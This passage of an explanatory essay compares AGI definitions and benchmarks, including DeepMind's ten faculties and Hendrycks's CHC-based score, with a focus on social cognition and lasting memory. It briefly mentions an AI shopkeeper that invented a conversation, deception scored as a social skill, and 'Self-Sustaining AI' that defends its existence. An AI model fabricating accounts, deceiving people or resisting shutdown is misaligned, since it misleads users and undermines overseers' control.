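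Under looser definitions, AGI can count as having already arrived. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey by Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI already exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not originally trained for. "A wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "every", and a system could cover a wide range without ever negotiating or remembering a client. But the sample is small and the survey is almost two years newer than AI Impacts' latest, so the wording is only one possible reason for the result.

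None of these comparisons isolates persistent identity, individuality or social competence. AI Impacts could do so with its existing method. It could ask a random half of its respondents the usual HLMI question and ask the other half the same question with the added requirement that the machine remember the people it works with from one year to the next. If the two dates were the same, either respondents had already assumed lasting memory or they expect it to be easy.

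## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its ten cognitive faculties

Forecasters need a single event whose date they can predict, but researchers describing progress can use a scale. *Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". The paper compared it to the standard levels of driving automation, which let people discuss a car that steers itself on the motorway without first agreeing on whether it is "self-driving".

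The scale's two axes are performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. An Emerging system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scale applies the same levels to narrow systems and classes Deep Blue as a Virtuoso at chess.

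To count as AGI at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. It wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics. They thought the definition in OpenAI's charter best matched Virtuoso AGI, and placed several academic definitions at Competent AGI. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what current systems can do but have different levels in mind.

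"Skilled adults" means adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, only people fluent in English count. The right group is less obvious for social skills such as negotiation. Nearly everyone negotiates, so a system could be compared with all adults or only with people who negotiate for a living. A system at the 50th percentile of all adults would probably rank much lower among professional negotiators.

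### Capabilities and processes

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

- focus on capabilities, not processes
- include both generality and performance
- cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not require physical ones
- ask what a system could do, not whether anyone has deployed it
- use realistic tasks that people value
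- describe a path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example knowing when to ask for help.

The first principle is to judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how. An AGI doesn't have to think or understand as a human does, be conscious, or have feelings. A system that can calm a frightened customer has that ability whether or not it feels sympathy. This rule is sensible for testers, who can see what a system does but usually can't see why.

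The rule is harder to apply to identity, because being the same agent as yesterday is neither something a system accomplishes nor a way of accomplishing things. If forty copies that share notes serve a client as well as one lasting agent would, the two arrangements show the same capability. Persistent identity and individuality therefore matter under this rule only if a system does some task worse without them.

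Under the fourth principle, a system that could do a job counts even if the law forbids its use or customers reject it, because Morris and colleagues didn't want AGI's existence to depend on legal and social obstacles.

### Social skills in the levels

Morris and colleagues criticized OpenAI's charter partly because emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. They wanted a test of AGI to measure, among other things, "interpersonal and intra-personal social intelligences", the two kinds of intelligence in Howard Gardner's theory that Pennachin and Goertzel had discussed but left off their list. Morris and colleagues also wanted the test to cover theory of mind, which they treated as a social form of metacognition. They argued that a system has to model its users accurately before it can be aligned with them.

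The 2023 framework includes social competence only as something a future test should measure, since Morris and colleagues did not propose a test themselves. It also leaves open how much social competence matters. According to one passage, a system is not an AGI at a given level if there are tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Most people can tell when a friend is upset, so a system that couldn't would fail. According to another passage, a system can count as general at a given level if it passes most of the tests at that level. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and did not give a number. Under this standard, a system could be very bad at reading people and still pass if tests of social skill made up a small enough part of the total.

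Social skills appear again in a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from doing a task without AI to handing it to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues thought that the top three levels, where AI acts as a collaborator, an expert or an agent, might work well only if the system had theory of mind and social-emotional skills. Autonomy is part of the charter's definition of AGI, but in the 2023 framework it is a choice about how to use a system. A company could own a Virtuoso AGI and use it only to check spelling. A system's lack of social skills might then be a reason not to let it work alone, but it would not disqualify the system as an AGI.

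### The ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a test should cover. Three of its 13 authors had also worked on the levels, including Shane Legg, whose 2007 definition of intelligence, written with Hutter, listed no human capacities. The new paper lists ten faculties and divides them into dozens of narrower abilities. It uses human abilities as the reference point because a system with all of them would be a historic milestone. Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier measures, including Chollet's and one based on human intelligence tests, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

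A waiter uses all ten faculties in an evening:

| Faculty | What it covers | The waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Hears the order over the noise |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements or computer actions | Reads the order back |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignores the argument at the bar |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction | Picks up the new menu |
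| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Still knows the order in the kitchen |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Works out that the soup contains beef stock, so the vegetarian can't have it |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Knows he forgets drinks, so he writes them down |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks | Clears two tables in one trip |
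| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in a particular field | Finds another dish when the salmon runs out |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately | Sees that a couple needs five more minutes |

Burnell and colleagues call the first eight faculties building blocks and the last two composite faculties, because solving problems and dealing with other people each require several of the other faculties at once. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most humans can. This is stricter than the 2012 roadmap, in which a system could skip a tenth of the tasks and still be "almost there". But they describe the list as a starting point and think some parts of human cognition may turn out not to matter for machines.

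### Comparing a system with people

The paper proposes a three-stage procedure. In the first stage, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities and vary in difficulty and format. Testers should keep the tasks private so that the system can't have seen the answers during training. An independent third party should check both the tasks and the results.

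In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school or its equivalent. Burnell and colleagues wanted a wide range of people who also had the knowledge and skills that adults usually develop through education.

The comparison group is therefore different from the one in the 2023 levels. This matters little for an ability that nearly all adults use, such as noticing that someone is bored, but it matters a lot for calculus. Most adults with a high-school education have forgotten whatever calculus they learned, so a system that did better than 99% of them might still be a poor mathematician.

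The third stage turns the results into a cognitive profile showing the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. Testers could add up the scores on the tasks within a faculty or fit a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty. Either way, Burnell and colleagues want them to report how uncertain each score is, since a poorly written prompt can lower a score and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

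They describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want to scrutinize that system further, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They do not say which profile would make a system an AGI.

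### Social cognition item by item

Social cognition has three parts in the taxonomy: social perception, theory of mind and social skills.

*Social perception* is the ability to interpret cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. A text-only chatbot can't see or hear these cues. Burnell and colleagues say elsewhere that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, so it is unclear whether the chatbot should score lower for this.

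*Theory of mind* covers reasoning about other people's beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, expectations and perspectives. The question from the 2012 roadmap, about where Sam thinks the ball is, tests reasoning about beliefs.

*Social skills* are the ability to recognize, understand and follow social norms and expectations. The taxonomy lists four:

- Cooperation is working with others toward shared goals.
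- Negotiation is working with others when goals conflict or don't fully match.
- Deception is misleading others by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions.
- Persuasion is influencing what others think or do.

Burnell and colleagues note that the last two could count as harmful. Deception can belong in a list of ways to follow social norms because some norms allow it, such as those of poker and surprise parties. Morris and colleagues had already leaned toward testing deception and persuasion because they thought most such skills have both good and bad uses.

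Because these are abilities, a system that is better at deception gets a higher score. Suppose one system succeeds at 90% of deception and persuasion tasks but only 50% of cooperation and negotiation tasks, while another succeeds at 70% of each kind. If testers average the four results, both systems score 70%. Most people would rather have the second as a colleague, but they would need the separate results to identify it.

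The taxonomy omits some social abilities from the 2012 roadmap, including empathy, altruism and relationships. Omitting the first two is arguably reasonable, since empathy is partly a feeling and altruism is a tendency rather than an ability. But maintaining a relationship is a skill that people can be good or bad at. A test of cooperation that ran for months would involve this skill, but the taxonomy doesn't require any test to last that long.

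Other faculties contain social abilities too. Recognizing individual speakers belongs to perception, expressing emotion in speech to generation, and knowledge of society and culture to memory. This makes a low score in social cognition hard to interpret. A system might get Sam's belief wrong because it doesn't understand that people can be mistaken, or because it has forgotten that Sam left the room. Burnell and colleagues want some tasks to isolate each faculty, but a composite faculty by definition combines others. Pairing each social task with a similar task that involves no people would partly solve this. If the system can keep track of which of two cameras recorded the ball being moved, but not of what Sam saw, the failure is probably in social cognition.

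Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed for every faculty, but they don't count it among the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Measuring response times would reveal the weakness of a system like the one Pennachin and Goertzel imagined, which solved social problems correctly but slowly.

### Memory and self-knowledge

The taxonomy includes two of the four parts of persistent identity, lasting memory and a self-model.

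The taxonomy covers lasting memory mainly as episodic memory, the ability to remember information about specific events, such as what happened, where and in what order. It also includes remembering to carry out a plan at the right time, such as buying milk on the next trip to the shop. Burnell and colleagues say that testers can judge memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. They set no minimum time, so a tester could ask about an event a minute or a year later. They note that many current systems learn only during training or within the context they are given, and that a robust system should keep learning and retain what it learns.

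The definition of episodic memory doesn't require the events to have happened to the system itself. If a new copy of the system read a full log of another copy's day, it could answer questions about that day as well as the other copy could.

Metacognition includes the self-model, which is a system's knowledge of its own abilities and limits, how it learns, what it has stored in memory and how it tends to behave. It also includes the ability to judge where a piece of information came from. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, failed at this when it described a conversation with a woman who did not exist.

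Burnell and colleagues add that self-knowledge could be a special case of knowledge about the world. On that view, a system might know its own habits the way a biographer knows her subject's. It could correctly report that a certain model tends to give in under pressure, and its score would not depend on whether it thought of that model as itself.

The taxonomy does not require a stable character. A system that was cautious in March and reckless in April could get full marks for knowing its tendencies if it noticed the change. The nearest requirement is the ability to set goals and keep to them, which comes under executive functions. Burnell and colleagues exclude propensities, including a system's willingness to take risks, its alignment with human values and how it interacts with people. They call propensities a critical area of study but beyond the scope of their paper.

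Dividing the work this way is reasonable because propensities don't suit a scale on which more is always better. It also means that two systems with identical profiles could behave very differently toward the people they work with.

No item tests whether a system is the same agent over time, or whether it is a single agent. Assigning ten scores to "a system" presupposes both. Testers could run the memory tasks on one copy and the social tasks on another at the same time, then combine the results. This seems harmless if the copies are identical, because they have the same abilities. It would be less harmless if the copies had worked separately for a year and stored different memories.

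### Scoring the whole system

Burnell and colleagues decided that testers should score the whole system, including the model, its harness and anything else built in. Developers often don't disclose how the parts work, and it may be impossible to separate them. Testing the model alone would also reveal little about how the product behaves when people use it. They point out that the human brain has specialized parts too, and nobody tests those separately before deciding how intelligent a person is.

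They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands her a calculator. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have varied with the harness.

Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a quiz about historical events tests how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and want testers to consider the problem for each test. They say human participants should at least have the same tools as the system, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the quiz a test of memory.

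Scoring the whole system helps the machine on lasting memory, because notes that the harness saves for the model count as part of the system's memory. But the score then applies only to that combination of model and harness. A customer who buys the same model without the notes gets a different system, which the published profile doesn't describe.

Testers can use the ten faculties to measure what one part of a system contributes. *Gubernaut* (2026) applies them to a controller that regulates an AI agent's simulated emotions. Its paired design measures what the controller changed, whereas a profile of the full system shows only how capable the whole agent is. The same method could show how much of a system's social score comes from the model and how much from its harness, but it requires access to the parts, which outside testers often don't have.

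### A system that is weak only in social cognition

Burnell and colleagues do not average scores across faculties. A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 40th in social cognition would have an average percentile of 93.1, but they would put it in the same category as any other system that falls below the median in any faculty. According to their paper, such a system has a significant cognitive weakness, will probably struggle in at least some real-world settings and cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

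A second system at the 51st percentile in all ten faculties would get a better assessment than the first, even though the first outperforms it in nine. The first would still be the better choice for someone who wanted a mathematical proof.

The verdict is also harsher than most people would give a human. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. The other ten people would each have at least one "significant" weakness, though we call such people generally intelligent.

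A defender of the framework could reply that it compares a machine with the range of human abilities, not with any one person. Someone who is bad with people can work as a night watchman and leave complaints to somebody else. But a company that advertises an AGI for every kind of office work is claiming that it can handle complaints too, so it is fair to test that ability. This seems right, but it means that few humans meet the framework's "human-level" standard.

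The profile would not show which jobs the system could do. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with poor social understanding to do badly in complex interactions with people. Such a system might do very well on GDPval, which leaves out live contact with clients, and badly as a hospital receptionist. But Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work, so they want anyone who deploys a system to test it on the actual work too.

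Under the 2023 levels, the same system might count as Virtuoso AGI, but only if its nine high scores held up against skilled adults and tasks requiring social skill were a small part of the test. Whether poor social skill disqualifies a system thus depends on whether social cognition has its own score or is combined with other abilities.

### The shortage of tests

No one could draw up that profile with the tests that existed in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues said good benchmarks covered problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but there were large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests were public, so models might have trained on the answers.

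Google announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, where Burnell and Kelly (2026) added executive functions to the list of gaps and invited the public to help fill them. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties. One of the five tracks was social cognition.

The blogger zxsimon, a winner in the executive functions track, doubts how much such tests can show. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. One model wrote that building a farm had been a mistake but that it must finish what it had started, and it kept building. Five human testers found the games trivial. But zxsimon points out that decades of research link human test scores to success at work, while little such research exists for language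 models, so a good score on a game may be a poor guide to how a model does on a real task. The same doubt applies to a quiz about other people's beliefs.

Several tests of social ability have appeared since the framework. *ZenGen* (2026) reports that the best model got about a quarter of one such test, SoMBench, wrong. Across all models, the average score was 69.3% for strategic interaction, 67.7% for handling norms and 65.9% for working out what others think and feel. Models did much worse on multiple-choice items than on more constrained questions. They often picked up one obvious social cue but lost track of other facts about the situation. For example, a model might notice that a colleague in an office dispute is angry but miss that she is also embarrassed and would like a way to back down.

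These scores are percentages of correct answers, but a profile requires the percentage of people who would have done worse. *CogGym* (2026) compared 50 language models with people on a much larger scale, using 258 commonsense reasoning experiments from 100 psychology papers. On text, the best model's fit to human judgments was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. The fit between two halves of the human participants was 0.93. Newer and larger models came closer to people, but the improvement was considerably slower than in mathematics and programming. The fit measures resemblance to people rather than skill, so a system that correctly judges a situation most people misjudge will score lower.

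Other tests have compared models with people directly, but with very few people. *NICE* (2026) tests five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 137 items, each of which involves ranking three responses to a social situation from best to worst. The human baseline is the average score of 14 native Chinese speakers with at least an undergraduate education, who are far from a representative sample. Even 14 typical adults would be too few to estimate a model's percentile precisely. A model whose true percentile was the 40th could easily be placed anywhere from about the 15th to the 65th, so the result wouldn't show whether it was above or below the median. With 1,000 people, the range would be about the 37th to the 43rd.

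*PerSo* (2026), which tests social intelligence in persuasion, had three human participants. On one of its tasks, the best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, scored 76%, while the best participant scored 75% and the three averaged 60%. The participants later helped label the correct answers, which may have inflated their scores. A fourth participant with a talent for persuasion could have outscored the model.

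## The definition based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from human intelligence tests. Burnell and colleagues later found this measure, among others, too narrow. The paper's 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of today's AI.

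The paper calls this a definition of human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI. It compares a system with one educated person rather than with the combined knowledge of educated people. It leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict which jobs machines will take over.

### A map of human abilities

Scores on some mental tests are more closely correlated than scores on others. People with large vocabularies also tend to know a fair amount of history, but they are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. For more than a century, psychologists have given people collections of tests and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find these clusters. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three of these psychologists, arranges the abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow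 abilities, such as remembering which name goes with which face, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this hierarchy.

Hendrycks and colleagues based ten abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and gave each one 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability into narrower ones, most worth 1 to 4 points, and described tasks for testing them. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

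They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after a trip to the shop | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
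| Working memory | Put three nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 30 seconds | 3 | 3 |
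| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5's score as 58 when the definition came out, and some later work uses that figure.

These results are for 2025 models. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Adam Khoja, one of those colleagues, expects rapid progress. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that closing the remaining gaps would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. In a later note on the article, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

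### Where social competence appears

The definition includes theory of mind, but only as one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, worth 2 points. In the sample question, a shopper named Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mold. It must also match human accuracy on two published tests, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. GPT-4 received neither point and GPT-5 received both.

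Two points out of 100 for theory of mind is not much, given that Google DeepMind made social cognition one of its ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the broad abilities include interpersonal skills throughout, and they give two examples besides theory of mind. Cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) comes under commonsense knowledge, and captioning images well requires recognizing emotions in faces.

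The tasks offer only partial support for this. The sample question about empathy asks whether people would typically get mad at someone who burned children for fun. The other commonsense questions concern a dropped bottle, boarding an airplane, and whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or bake bread. GPT-4 received full marks for commonsense and none for theory of mind, so a system can apparently show all the empathy these questions require and still fail to work out what Mary knows in the theory of mind question.

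Faces get even less attention. The definition mentions facial expressions under image recognition, but the two tests it requires there are standard tests of recognizing objects and animals. The sample images for captioning show a baby holding a toothbrush and a ferret resting its head on a remote control. A system could also get half the points for visual perception without being able to tell a smile from a scowl, because it needs to be proficient at only one of five tasks, such as spotting what is missing from a picture of an airplane.

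A few other tasks involve people. A system earns one point for holding a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions, which is the closest the definition comes to testing live interaction. Another task gives the system 60 seconds to list ways of getting a reluctant child to go to school. The score depends on the number and originality of the ideas, not on whether they would work.

Counted generously, social skills are worth 9 of the 100 points. That count includes theory of mind, commonsense, visual perception and conversation, although most of the commonsense and perception tasks have nothing to do with people. No task requires cooperating, negotiating or maintaining a relationship, so a system could score 100 and still negotiate badly.

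Leaving out negotiation changes which systems meet the definition. Well-educated adults negotiate with their landlords and their teenage children, and doing it well takes the versatility that the definition is supposed to measure. A defender could say that the definition measures cognitive ability and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave job skills to economic measures of AI, but negotiation isn't only a job skill.

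The list's origin may be part of the explanation. The paper's appendix matches most of its tasks to an ability in CHC theory but gives no match for theory of mind, so the authors may have added it themselves. They acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and give one example of an omission, the bodily skill in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. They don't mention Gardner's interpersonal intelligence or discuss whether emotional intelligence should count as a separate ability.

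### The amnesia argument

The definition gives lasting memory much more weight than theory of mind. Long-term memory storage carries 10 points, and GPT-5 scored 0. To check that a system is storing information, testers must ask their questions in a new session, after the system has had two days' or a week's worth of other experiences.

One point is for remembering events in context. The tester might ask the system to summarize what they discussed a week ago, or whether they talked about one subject before or after another. Another point is for remembering a user's preferences without a reminder. In one example, a user wants to end her formal emails with "Best" and emails to her partner with "Love". A week later, the system should still use the right sign-off for each.

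Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system without long-term memory has a form of "amnesia", because it has to learn the context again in every interaction. Developers work around this by giving the model a huge amount of text to read each time, such as all of a company's code, which uses working memory to make up for the missing long-term memory. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. A new employee with no long-term memory could manage for a few days by rereading all her emails every morning, but after five years there would be too many to read in a day.

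Developers also connect models to tools that look up facts in a database. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this helps with facts but don't consider it a substitute for a memory that keeps changing with experience. They call both workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that mistaking them for real breadth leads to wrong estimates of when AGI will arrive.

This view is stricter than Google DeepMind's, which counts notes saved by the harness as part of a system's memory. Testers must switch off external tools. The rule gives internet search as an example but doesn't specify whether a notebook that the system keeps for itself also counts. If it does, the same product could pass a memory test at Google DeepMind and fail this one. The paper suggests that a real long-term memory might be an extra module that continually adjusts the model's weights. But a client whose adviser remembers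 her divorce won't care whether the information was in the weights or in a file. The practical claim that the workarounds fail as the history grows is a stronger argument, and testers could check it by making the history longer.

No memory task specifies a delay longer than a week, so a system that forgot everything after ten days could get all 10 points. That would be enough memory to manage the final week of planning a wedding, but not to advise a family on its finances for ten years.

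The definition covers little else about persistent identity. No task tests what the system knows about itself, or whether it behaves the same way from month to month. Another 4 points are for not making things up, which is relevant to false memories such as Claudius's memory of a conversation with Sarah. But most of the sample questions are about public facts. One is how Napoleon won a South African campaign that never happened.

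The tasks are also based on the assumption that there is one system to test. A new copy with the same stored memories could pass the memory tasks, as with Google DeepMind's episodic memory. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers objects that the checklist treats intelligence as belonging to a single node, when it may be spread across several agents that work together. Specialists who each excel at one of the ten abilities might fail as a team because they coordinate badly, and adding up their points would not show this.

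Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI's ability to survive as separate from AGI. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" as an AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. This seems right, since a simple computer worm can keep running for years without being able to summarize a short story, and a very intelligent system might do nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

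### Why 98 points are not enough

A system with every ability on the list except theory of mind would score 98, and one that lacked only the ability to store long-term memories would score 90. Neither would be an AGI, because the threshold is 100.

The weights therefore don't affect which systems qualify, only how close a system appears to be. Theory of mind has twice as many points as musical judgment, but a system that lacks either one falls short. Khoja forecasts a score of 95, which a system could reach without any theory of mind and without being able to remember stories, films or events from one week to the next. The score might therefore mislead anyone who reads "95%" as "nearly an educated adult".

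Few educated adults would score 100. To get all the points for finding the rule behind a pattern, a system has to perform at or above the 90th percentile of a human population, with patterns presented both in words and in pictures. At most about one person in ten could do that. A score of 100 also requires competition-level geometry, calculus and the ability to spot a wrong note in a piece of music. A deaf law professor would fall several points short. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree, so "a well-educated adult" is a misleading description of the standard.

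"A Definition of AGI" acknowledges that the total can also hide a serious weakness. It compares the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and says that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would be severely limited. It therefore recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. People who think AGI has arrived reply that amnesia leaves intelligence intact.

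### Averages that penalize gaps

Each ability carries 10 points, so the AGI score is an ordinary average. As percentages, GPT-5's results are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. This method lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root, does not. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its results is 0.

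Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise. He used a family of averages with the formula

AGIₚ = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten percentages and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. At 0 the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. For a system with just two scores, 90 and 10, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18. Since there is no obvious reason to prefer one value of p, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1.

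Using the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5, he gets these results:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a full score, because a single zero would make the geometric mean 0. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A replacement a thousand times smaller would lower it to 8, although GPT-5's memory would be no worse. His combined measure is less sensitive, and would fall only from 24 to about 22 if the zero stayed a zero.

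The measure gives the most weight to the worst weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 61, but its score on his measure would more than double, from 24 to about 55. The larger increase is the more useful signal if memory is the bottleneck, but otherwise it greatly exaggerates a modest improvement.

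Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle benchmark on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. His measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24, which is much closer to those results than 58 is. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different scales may not mean the same thing.

The measure treats the two incomplete systems very differently. A system that lacks only memory storage drops from 90 to about 38. One that lacks only theory of mind stays at about 98, because the missing ability is averaged into a reasoning score of 80%. Fourati notes in his appendix that averages can hide gaps this way, and he applies geometric means within each ability as well. GPT-4's score for general knowledge then falls from 80% to 6%, because it had a zero for culture. A zero for theory of mind would similarly reduce the reasoning score from 80% to 6% and the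 overall result to about 72. How much social competence matters therefore depends on whether theory of mind is a main heading or a subheading under reasoning, and on whether the averages within each heading also penalize gaps.

None of these averages changes which systems count as AGI, because each reaches 100 only when every score is 100. They matter to someone who wants to know how far a system is from AGI. Fourati himself doesn't think any single number can capture general intelligence.

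### Objections to giving machines human tests

A short test can tell you a lot about a person because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. An employer who gives an applicant a reasoning test learns something about how she will handle work that the test doesn't cover. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that reasoning tests predict people's results on other cognitive tests but won't necessarily predict an AI's. They therefore treat each test as a direct measure of one ability and give all ten abilities equal weight, since nobody knows which matter most in a machine.

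That approach is sensible for the abilities on the list, but it makes omissions more serious. A tester who skipped cooperation might still guess how well a person cooperates from their other results. If such guesses don't work for machines, the only way to find out whether a machine can cooperate is to test it. The paper cites research showing that many abilities of AI models rise together with the computing power used to train them, so a high score may give some information about untested abilities. But a machine's abilities can also differ widely, as with GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

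A company could also train its model on questions very similar to those in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues want testers to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind, and they keep their own sets of pattern puzzles private. They define tasks rather than a fixed exam, so testers can switch to better tests as these appear. Passing a published test is usually necessary but not sufficient. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and readers can judge whether the grading is reasonable. However, two careful graders may give different scores. This hardly matters when the score is 57, but it could decide whether a system with 99 points is declared an AGI.

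Another objection is that the tests may be poor or biased measures even of people. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thinks tests of AGI are flawed just as IQ tests are. The definition uses one of her examples of an imperfect IQ test, the pattern test Raven's Progressive Matrices, for 4 of its 100 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and depend on a particular culture, and they suggest adapting them for other languages. One example asks whether most people in the country would know a certain piece of video-game music. Hendrycks and colleagues also refer readers to published criticism of CHC theory, though they call it the best-supported model of human intelligence.

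The definition's speed tests compare a system with an average educated adult, and time spent thinking counts against it. GPT-5 lost 7 of the 10 points for speed, partly because it handles images and sound slowly. Speed can matter a great deal in a conversation, so slowness would be a problem for Pennachin and Goertzel's slow but logical social reasoner. It is harder to see why an otherwise capable system should fail to be an AGI because it is slow at moving a virtual mouse. The definition includes the mouse test because CHC theory has an ability called movement time. It also includes theory of mind, for which the appendix names no such source, so it could have included negotiation too.

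## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, four academics argued in a Nature comment that current language models have human-level general intelligence. In September, Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The academics' claim is easier to test than Brockman and Huang's because the academics explained what they meant by general intelligence and what evidence they would accept.

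### What the Nature comment counts as evidence

The comment is by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in several domains, and depth, meaning doing well in them. The examples of domains include mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Dealing with other people isn't among them, though "almost all cognitive tasks" presumably includes a good deal of it.

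They don't think general intelligence has an exact threshold. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that people can recognize clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They also want to judge machines the way we judge people. We decide whether other people understand from accumulated evidence of what they say and do and which problems they can solve, without looking inside their heads.

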